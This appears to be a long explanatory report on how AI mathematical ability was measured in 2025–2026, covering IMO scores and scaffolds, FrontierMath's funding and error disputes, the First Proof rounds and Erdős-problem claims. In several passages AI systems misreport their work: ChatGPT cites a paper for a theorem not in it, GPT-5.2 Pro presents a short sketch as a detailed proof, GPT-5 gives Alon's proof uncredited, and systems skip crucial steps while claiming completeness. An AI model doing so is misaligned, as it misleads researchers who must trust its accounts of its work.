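Tao responded to the 2025 announcements by imagining a team leader who changes the rules for the students. The leader might give them several days, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, let all six work together, and offer hints. The leader then submits only the best solution, or quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that would normally win no medals might win gold. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported results from companies that had not disclosed their methods in advance.

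The 2025 runs kept to the time limit and needed no translation, so part of Tao's argument doesn't apply to them. But neither company disclosed how many attempts its system made in parallel or how much computing power it used. A program that explores many approaches and submits one solution is more like Tao's cooperating team than a student working alone. His argument makes the comparison with human medallists unreliable, but it isn't evidence that the solutions came from the training data.

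In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), Yichen Huang and Lin Yang measured how much a scaffold can improve Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model. The scaffold has the model write and improve a solution, then prompts it to grade the solution strictly and list the errors. The model revises its proof in response, and the scaffold accepts a proof only after it passes this check several times. They also instruct the model to state plainly when its solution is only partial.

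Without this scaffold, Gemini scored 31.6% on the 2025 paper, even counting only the best of 32 attempts at each problem. With it, Gemini solved five of the six problems. Huang and Yang later got the same result with xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which had scored 21.4% and 38.1% without it. On Problem 6, Gemini answered 4,048, the number given by the diagonal arrangement.

In the first version of their paper, they told the model to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinate geometry on Problem 2. Naming the technique reveals much of the solution to an easy problem. They later reported that the model solved both without the hints. The model also used more computing with the scaffold than without it, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computing rather than from the checking.

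Their result supports the critics who say that a model without a scaffold would not have won gold. But the scaffold contained no solutions. Gemini wrote and checked them itself, and the scaffold mostly helped it find and repair its own mistakes. Whether that makes the achievement the model's is a question that also arises outside olympiads.

### Perfect scores at IMO 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores of 42, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. Several other systems also took the paper, with different graders:

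| System | Points | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organizers |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organizers |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO organizers |
| Four systems tested by the investor Deedy Das | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |
| Claude Fable 5, tested with AutoFyn | 42 | AI models, with review by former medallists |

Huawei has the strongest evidence of official confirmation. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes Dolinar congratulating the company on "a perfect score of 42 points", although the article is a reposted company announcement. For Xiaohongshu, the main evidence is the company's own statement, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), that the contest committee had organized the grading. The companies received the problems after the students had finished,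 and Xiaohongshu said that nobody was allowed to give hints, edit answers or choose among solutions.

GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* also carried Das's claim that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI had earned full marks. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that agents based on Claude, not the IMO, had graded them. NVIDIA's experience is a reason for caution about such scores. Moshkov and colleagues report that their system's own checker and a separate panel of AI judges both gave its proofs about 32 points, while the official graders gave 30, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The AI judges were too generous on Problems 3 and 6, where the proofs earned only one point each.

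The official scores also reflect whole systems rather than models alone. Van Weelie (2026) notes in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that Xiaohongshu's perfect score came from a variant of its model in a custom scaffold that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to check and improve them. The company released a different version to the public a month later. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, neither Chinese company had published enough detail for outsiders to compare how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.

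NVIDIA did publish these details. Its system started each problem with 384 attempts from three versions of the model, using prompts that suggested different strategies, such as looking for counterexamples. Two versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the system revised the most promising ones for up to seven more rounds. The run used about 4,800 hours of graphics processor time and generated 2.31 billion tokens. The system could not look up solutions online, but Tao's objection to comparing such systems with students still applies.

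*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compared five models on the 2026 olympiad, which appeared after all their training cutoffs. Each model took the test both in its own company's coding agent and in AutoFyn, a scaffold common to all five. AutoFyn raised the score of GLM 5.2, an open model, from 20.7 to 32.0 but added only 2.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both scaffolds. The models that the study classes as below the frontier did not solve Problem 3 in any of their eighteen runs across the two scaffolds. NVIDIA kept its own system searching after the contest ended, but it made no progress on Problem 3 either.

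## FrontierMath and its secret problems

In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, unpublished problems that mathematicians had written for it. Unlike olympiad problems, which have to stay secret only until the exam, these were meant to stay secret for years so that Epoch AI could test each new model on the same ones. Critics soon pointed out that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to them.

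### Problems with a checkable answer

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The original 300 problems came in three tiers. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to graduate coursework, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems of the early stage of a doctorate. In July 2025 Epoch added 50 harder problems as Tier 4. Most of their authors were professors or postdocs, who spent a few weeks on a small piece of research in their own field and turned the result into a question with a definite answer.

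Epoch has published a few problems as samples. In one, the model must find a polynomial p(x) of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The curve always includes the line x = y. For x³ − 3x, it consists of that line and an ellipse, which is only two pieces. The polynomial must also have real coefficients, contain only odd powers, start with x¹⁹ and end with −19x. The model must submit the value of p(19).

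The polynomial x¹⁹ gives only straight lines. Because 19 is prime, a theorem about permutation groups that William Burnside proved in the early 1900s leaves only one other family, the Chebyshev polynomials. The remaining conditions narrow that family to a single polynomial, which turns 2 cos θ into 2 cos 19θ and whose curve consists of one line and nine ellipses. The calculation is then easy. It uses a sequence that starts with 2 and 19, where each later number is 19 times the previous one minus the one before that. The first new number is 359, and the eighteenth is the answer, 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

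According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason and run Python code within a limit of a million tokens before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. A program runs the function and awards one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. This means no grader has to read the reasoning, and a model is unlikely to score by guessing an answer such as a 25-digit number.

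### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%

At launch, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. Tao, who had seen some of the hardest ones, thought it might take several years for AI to solve them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

Epoch had not run that test. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset and had tested o3 in-house, and that Epoch had not yet verified the result. The economist Paul Romer quoted the post in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

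The two figures don't measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more compute, and notes that OpenAI's test covered 180 problems and Epoch's 290. OpenAI also changed the model between the announcement and the release. Although none of this is evidence of cheating, it means that customers could not get the performance OpenAI had advertised. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, makes the same complaint about a later OpenAI score of 32%.

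### From three Tier 4 problems to forty

Tier 4 opened in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%, according to Sina. A few days later, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) put the best score at 6.3%, less than one problem higher. Epoch announced later records in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give scores on the corrected set that Epoch released in June 2026. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards the score.

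| Model | Score | Problems solved | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | About 31 of 41 | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 of 41 | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | Corrected |

The correction began when OpenAI found more errors than it had expected while testing its models. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. In May 2026 Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and deleted another 12, 42% in total. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and deleted seven, leaving 43.

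Scores from before and after that date are therefore not comparable, but the correction's largest possible effect can be calculated. If o4-mini had failed all seven deleted problems and would have solved all 12 corrected ones, its three solved problems would become 15 of 41, or 37%, so better models must account for most of the rise to 97.6%. The same assumptions would raise GPT-5.4 Pro from 38% to 73%, almost level with GPT-5.5, so the correction could account for most of the biggest jump in the table.

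Testing conditions changed too. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its usual software kept timing out. OpenAI's table lists each model's best result at any effort setting. There are only 41 problems, so small gaps mean little. Sina gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, which is one problem more than OpenAI's figure.

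The errors also affect how earlier results should be interpreted. After GPT-5 came out, Epoch ran it 32 times and pooled the results with those of other models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that at least one model had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that this share would stay below 70% however many times the models were rerun. If 42% of the problems had errors, only 58% were sound. Some of the faulty problems may have been solvable as written, but much of the apparent ceiling probably came from errors in the benchmark rather than the models' limits.

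### What OpenAI could see

Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only in December 2024, around the time of the o3 announcement. After a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, raised the issue, Epoch gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 original problems, owned them, and had access to both the questions and the solutions. Epoch was still finalizing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI, so there was no finished held-out set for checking the 25% claim when OpenAI made it.

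Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch AI could not name OpenAI publicly without its permission, which OpenAI gave shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch conceded that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," wrote Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu, as quoted in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

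Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post wanted the promise in writing, since breaking a binding commitment would be legally riskier. OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This denial covers more than training, which matters because a company could raise its score without training on the problems, for instance by testing several versions of a model on the benchmark and releasing the best one. Outsiders cannot check either the promise or the denial.

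OpenAI's access later became more limited. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private questions in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20.

### Scores on the held-out problems

If OpenAI's access to some FrontierMath problems had helped its models, they should do better on those problems than on the ones OpenAI didn't have. Epoch published this comparison for several models.

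| Model and tier | Problems with solutions available to OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4 the models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have. The held-out problems may be easier, since Epoch AI has not shown that the two groups are equally hard. Still, leaked solutions would produce the opposite result, and Epoch AI concluded there was "no evidence of over-fitting". The difference in Tiers 1–3 went in the other direction, though Epoch AI found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. With so few held-out problems in those tiers, a modest advantage could easily go undetected. OpenAI also had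 the wording of all the Tiers 1–3 problems, so that comparison can detect only the benefit of having the solutions.

Even held-out problems become less secret when models are tested on them. When Epoch typed the Tier 4 problems into ChatGPT, their text passed through OpenAI's systems. Epoch kept the text off the developer's systems when testing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 by running the model on another company's computers.

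The faulty answer key provides evidence that doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI, though only from one problem. A model that had memorized the key would also have memorized its mistakes. PLD1, one of the published samples, had an error in its wording, and Epoch AI later found that several models had been giving the correct answer to the question as printed instead of the official answer. They were evidently working the problem out, even though it was available online.

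Anthropic's scores are even better evidence. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 by about 13 points, although OpenAI was the only AI company with access to any of the private solutions. OpenAI has not given a separate held-out score for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra missed only one of the 41 problems. Even if all seven deleted problems had been held out, 13 held-out problems would remain, so Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. OpenAI's access therefore can't explain Astra's result unless Epoch stopped withholding those problems.

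### Correct answers without proofs

FrontierMath scores only the final answer. To get the degree-19 problem right, a model only has to identify that the Chebyshev polynomial meets the conditions. It doesn't need Burnside's theorem, which is the hard part of showing that no other polynomial does.

Models have benefited from this. When Tier 4 opened, they had solved three of its problems between them. According to Sina, those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who works on counting problems, contributed two problems that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were the first to solve. He accepted the solutions as valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. A typical shortcut is to compute many cases, find a formula that fits them, and assume it always holds.

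Assumptions of this kind can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Another Tier 4 author thought models were failing his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed to attempt the proof in his own research and had found that the truth was more subtle.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems mostly approved of GPT-5.2's work. The number theorist Ken Ono approved of a solution to his problem, though he found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional geometry, responded to a correct answer by suggesting a harder version of his problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too. A model that had memorized the first answer or guessed it by luck would probably have failed the harder version. But the comments cover only a few problems, and Epoch chose which comments to publish.

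Jiang and colleagues caution that better scores on exact answers do not by themselves show that a model can write formal proofs. The USAMO results of early 2025 support the same caution about ordinary proofs. FrontierMath scores are therefore limited as evidence of proof-writing ability, but this doesn't suggest that the answers came from the training data. A model that experiments with numbers and guesses a formula still has to find an answer that nobody gave it.

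### Known theorems behind secret questions

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint and had evidently overestimated how much new work the problem required. Epoch AI's rules allow models to look up mathematics papers.

The degree-19 problem is a smaller example of the same thing. It looks hard, but a solver who recognizes that it is about Chebyshev polynomials can finish it with a few lines of code. On the scale of novelty used earlier, this is a known technique applied to a new problem. A Tier 4 problem that took its author weeks to develop may well require a new combination of known ideas, and recognizing which theorem applies can be most of the difficulty for human mathematicians too.

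Outsiders can rarely tell which description fits, because Epoch keeps the problems and most of the solutions private. This secrecy protects FrontierMath from contamination, but it also prevents critics from comparing a solution with earlier work, so the public has to rely on the authors' comments.

### The saturation of Tier 4

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Pantone, who had written that problem as well, said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Epoch had once warned on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

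Epoch based its declaration on a cumulative count, in which a problem counts as solved once any model has solved it in any run. Such a count can be much higher than the number of problems a model solves reliably. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six problems in each of two runs but eight in total. The difference hardly mattered by the time of Astra, since a single model's score had reached 40 of 41.

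Saturation is strong evidence that current models can find the answers to difficult, unpublished questions across many fields of mathematics. The benchmark can't show whether they can solve problems that mathematicians hadn't yet solved, because each problem's author had already solved it. When GPT-5.4 Pro held the Tier 4 record, Epoch also tried it on a separate collection of unsolved problems. It solved none, and its new observations on one of them were of a kind the problem's author had expected and considered fairly uninteresting. Astra did slightly better on the unsolved problems in FrontierMath Erdős, where Adamczewski and Bloom scored it at 3%, or two of 68 problems.

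## First Proof: research lemmas with unpublished proofs

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) requires complete proofs, not just the final answers that FrontierMath scores. Its ten questions came up in the research of the eleven mathematicians who launched it, mostly as lemmas, smaller results that a longer argument depends on. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that its author had not yet published. The mathematicians posted the questions on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until the end of 13 February. Anyone could attempt the questions in between.

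### Between open problems and secret benchmarks

Nobody knows beforehand whether current methods can solve an open problem, but the First Proof questions all had short proofs, so a failure means the system missed a proof that a mathematician had found. Each question's author could also compare any attempt with a correct proof. Because the organizers fixed the list in advance, readers can count the failures, which is rarely possible with announcements about open problems.

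Unlike FrontierMath's problems, the First Proof questions were public from the start. Only the proofs stayed secret for about a week. Nobody can reuse the questions as a test, but outsiders can examine the proofs and the mistakes.

The questions were not completely secret, because the mathematicians had tested about twenty candidates on Google's and OpenAI's models to choose the final ten. They switched off data sharing, but understood that Google would still keep the text for three days and OpenAI for thirty. They dropped any question for which a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about.

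### First-round results

The organizers gave each question to two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, without any follow-up. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten, and Google DeepMind used Aletheia, a Gemini-based agent that had earlier attempted 700 Erdős problems. The organizers did not grade the companies' proofs, so the last two columns show the companies' own conclusions after consulting experts.

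| Question | Public models | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | No claim | No answer |
| 2 | Failed | Claim withdrawn | Correct |
| 3 | Failed | No claim | No answer |
| 4 | Failed | Likely correct | No answer |
| 5 | Right statement, flawed proof | Likely correct | Correct |
| 6 | Failed | Likely correct | No answer |
| 7 | Failed | No claim | Correct |
| 8 | Repairable errors | No claim | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
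| 9 | Correct | Likely correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Likely correct | Correct |

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a good deal of human involvement. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. They passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style, and for some questions they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The model was still in training that week. It solved Questions 9 and 10 early on, then Question 6, and Question 4 two days later. OpenAI first thought the model's proof for Question 2 was probably right, but withdrew the claim after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

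Aletheia had much less help. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that staff pasted in the questions unchanged, put the output through a fixed checking prompt, and altered nothing. They sent the proofs to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline. But they ran two versions of the agent and, as they admit, drew on their own expertise to choose the better proof for each question. One version solved four questions and the other five, so the total of six depends on that choice.

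Google also found the assessors, at least two academics per question, some of them partly affiliated with the company. The seven who read the proof for Question 8 broadly agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a proof with some sketchy steps counted as publishable after minor revisions. On Question 7, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a later study, supports Google's experts by also treating one version's proof as invalid and the other's as valid.

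### A question that models solved

Question 10, from Tammy Kolda, concerns a huge data table with most of its entries missing. Fitting a compact description to the table means solving a large system of equations. If one side of the table has length 1,000 and the description has 10 components, there are 10,000 equations, and a standard solver needs on the order of a trillion operations.

The problem is how to use the conjugate gradient method, which starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. Each improvement requires multiplying a vector by the system's matrix. A naive multiplication computes every entry in the table, which might have a billion, but the equations use only the observed entries. If a million entries are observed, computing only those reduces each step to about 40 million operations, so even hundreds of steps take far less computation than the standard solver.

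Kolda judged the best public model's answer correct and more efficient than her own. She then searched for the technical name of this kind of multiplication and found the main idea in a 2016 paper, which the model had not cited. The answer therefore appears to apply a known technique to a new problem, although Kolda, an expert, had not thought of using it.

### A question that neither company claimed

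In Question 3, Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states with odds that depend only on the current state. In the long run, the chain had to spend a specified share of its time in each state. Williams gave these shares as ratios of certain polynomials, which the chain's rules could not use.

The public models mostly used a standard method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Suppose three states, A, B and C, should have shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. At each step, the algorithm picks one of the other two states at random. It always moves there if that state has a larger share. If the share is smaller, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the smaller share to the larger. A move from A to C then happens in 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12 of all steps, and a move from C to A in 1/6 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/12. The flows between the other pairs balance in the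 same way, so the shares don't change.

This recipe works for any shares because its rules include them, which Williams had ruled out. Some answers hid the problem by replacing the polynomials with an equivalent formula. Others solved a related question that Williams and two colleagues had already answered in print. One version of Aletheia also produced an attempt, but the checking prompt rejected it.

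### Earlier work behind the answers

Martin Hairer, who set Question 1, had posted a note with a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage, so the organizers' statement that the answers had never appeared on the internet was not quite right. GPT-5.2 Pro found the note but wrongly cited it as a detailed proof, so Hairer did not accept the answer.

Questions 5, 9 and 10 are the only ones that both companies claimed to have solved, and all three are closely related to published work. Question 9, by Joe Kileel, extends a theorem he published with two colleagues in 2024. For Question 5, the public models' proofs and the human proof all followed the outline of an earlier paper. This pattern suggests that the systems did best where they could build on published work. It is weaker evidence of copying, since on Question 9, for example, the public model's argument differed from Kileel's.

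Question 7 is the best evidence for originality in the first round. Shmuel Weinberger had listed it as an open problem in a 2023 book before he and two colleagues solved it, and their proof was unpublished. His comments explain why a tempting approach cannot work, and one version of Aletheia used that approach. The other version produced the proof that the experts accepted, after using about ten times as much computation as the agent had needed on any earlier problem.

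### The second round

Outsiders could not verify how much human help the systems had received in the February round, so the organizers ran every system themselves in the second. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each system received ten new problems, had 24 hours, and could submit one solution to each with no further human contact. The organizers published the costs, the logs and every solution, including the failures. These rules addressed three of Tao's complaints about AI mathematics: unreported failures, undisclosed costs and hidden human guidance.

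They also replaced the companies' assessors with thirty specialists, who reviewed 39 submissions under code names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each submission. To settle the kind of disagreement that had arisen over Question 8, the organizers defined a minor revision as a correction that the referee felt sure a mathematician in the field could make and saw no need to check. A proof passed if the editors, after reading the referees' reports, rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

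The organizers also tightened the selection of problems. They tested candidate problems only on models whose providers would keep no data, and discarded two that turned out to be too close to existing results. None of the tested models solved any of the final ten.

| System | Main model | Proofs that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
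| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a scaffold | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. UCLA's scaffold passed the same five problems as the bare model, at 41 times the cost. Tao, who later cited First Proof as an independent assessment of AI, was one of the scaffold's principal investigators. ProofCouncil solved two problems that the bare model did not, but submitted nothing on Problem 6 because of errors at OpenAI's end. The organizers thought it would plausibly have passed that problem too, since the bare model did. This may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as "six or seven". Momus's team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run.

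The test's design partly guarantees the result reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Only problems that people had already solved could be included, and no single mathematician attempted all ten.

### What the referees said about originality and style

Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had published in 2025. He had changed the setting so that nobody could apply the theorem directly, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof into the new setting. Momus applied the original theorem unchanged and failed. Two of the successful systems reused his terminology or even his labels without citing his paper, and the third cited it only as background. The organizers wrote that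 such a submission from a person would have been flagged for plagiarism. But the successful systems still had to find or recall the right paper and adapt its argument.

Problem 3 shows more independence. Each of a set of weights that add up to 1 is included independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the included total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. For example, p = 0.4 fails with three weights of 1/3, because the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two are included, which happens 35.2% of the time.

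Values of p of the form 1/k, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, always work. If each weight is dropped at random into one of k boxes, some box must end up with at least 1/k of the total. Every box has the same chance of doing so, and these chances must add up to at least 1, so each is at least 1/k.

The people who posed the problem had connected it to a famous conjecture, which let them prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that connection, but besides the 1/k case, it proved the inequality for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which the referees considered new. Neither solution settles every p, so a solution could pass here without being complete.

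ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, on a type of random equation, was complete and original. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. It used a different approach from the human proof and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

Nobody made substantial progress on Problem 4, which Larry Guth contributed. ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that isn't in it and is essentially the statement to be proved. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas they needed.

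The referees often complained that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and rushed the hardest ones. One solution to Problem 9 included a justification for (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's failed attempt at Problem 8 covered easy material at length and then dismissed the crucial step as a standard argument. A non-expert could easily mistake such a proof for a complete one.

### Limits of the design, and a third round

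The second round admitted only public models, so its results don't cover Aletheia or other unreleased systems. The systems could also fetch papers during the test, so the design protects against leaked answers but not against reliance on close earlier work. Adamczewski and Bloom object that the referees' verdicts are subjective and that the laborious grading must be repeated for each new system. OpenAI and Anthropic donated to the project, though the organizers say none of this money went to the editors.

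*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores from a third round, whose solutions came out on 14 October 2026. The organizers again ran the systems themselves, on ten new problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, and MerLean four, all with web search. Siege, which is based on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five, while Humanize, an open-weight system, solved none. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine in four months may reflect rapid progress, easier problems, or both, since nobody has shown that the two sets were equally hard.

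## Erdős problems: found in the literature or solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and posed hundreds of problems that he could not solve, some with cash prizes. These problems have become a popular test for AI systems. The First Proof organizers had a proof for every question they set, but it is often unclear whether anyone has already solved a given Erdős problem.

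### What "open" means on Bloom's website

Thomas Bloom's website gives each Erdős problem a number, a page and a discussion thread, and marks it as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. Erdős's problems and other people's solutions to them are scattered across many publications. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025), "open" in practice roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and failed to find it.

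Literature searches can easily miss an existing solution. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University and one of the paper's coauthors, spent time on Problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found a solution in a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős". Bloom's numbering dates only from 2024, so searching for a problem's number doesn't turn up older papers.

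### The claim of October 2025

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted on X that he and Sawhney had used thousands of GPT-5 queries and "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open". This was accurate, though a reader could easily miss that the solutions came from old papers. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then falsely wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

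Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about, and "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the *Sparks* study and now worked at OpenAI, had also announced that two researchers had solved ten problems over a weekend with GPT-5's help. He deleted his post too, apologized, and said that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the literature.

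In a November paper, Bubeck, Sawhney, Sellke and others put the ten problems in a chapter called "Deep literature search". They designed the task as retrieval, with prompts that gave GPT-5 a link to a problem or a screenshot of it and told it to search the internet for a solution, even though the site listed the problem as open.

The answer to Problem 1043 was still difficult to retrieve. The problem concerns polynomials with leading coefficient 1, and the region of the complex plane where such a polynomial's absolute value is at most 1. For zⁿ, this region is a disk of radius 1, whose projection onto any line has length 2. The question is whether every such region has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, with a region whose projections are all longer than 2.386. But his answer was a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work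 was in an earlier paper in German. Even the published review of the 1961 paper didn't mention it. GPT-5 found the remark and translated the German proofs.

Bubeck and colleagues separately claim a new solution to Problem 848. GPT-5 supplied one idea for it, and people on Bloom's site had already supplied others.

They also describe a case outside the Erdős collection in which retrieval looked like discovery. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it gave an elegant proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, though GPT-5 Pro named his paper when asked later. The simplest explanation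 is that the model had learned Alon's proof, although two mathematicians may find the same proof independently.

After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began posting failed searches as well. If several models look for an earlier solution and find none, that is modest evidence that none exists.

### Problem 397 and a selection test

Problem 397 is about B(n), the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. The first four values are 2, 6, 20 and 70. The question is whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of some values of B(n) to equal a product of others, with no n used twice.

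In January 2026 Neel Somani, a software engineer, announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had proved there are infinitely many ways. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, had formalized the proof. It rests on a single identity, which comes from looking at how fast B grows:

1. Each value divided by the one before follows a simple rule: B(n + 1)/B(n) = 4 − 2/(n + 1). For example, 20/6 = 4 − 2/3.
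2. Applying the rule three times shows that B(a)B(2a + 2) divided by B(a + 1)B(2a) is 4 − 1/(2a + 1)².
3. This has the same form as the first rule, so it equals B(c + 1)/B(c) if c + 1 = 2(2a + 1)².
4. Therefore B(a)B(2a + 2)B(c) = B(a + 1)B(2a)B(c + 1), and every a from 2 upwards gives a different solution.

When a is 2, c is 49, and the identity becomes B(2)B(6)B(49) = B(3)B(4)B(50). The small factors multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the left and 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the right. The ratio of these products is 3.96, which equals B(50)/B(49).

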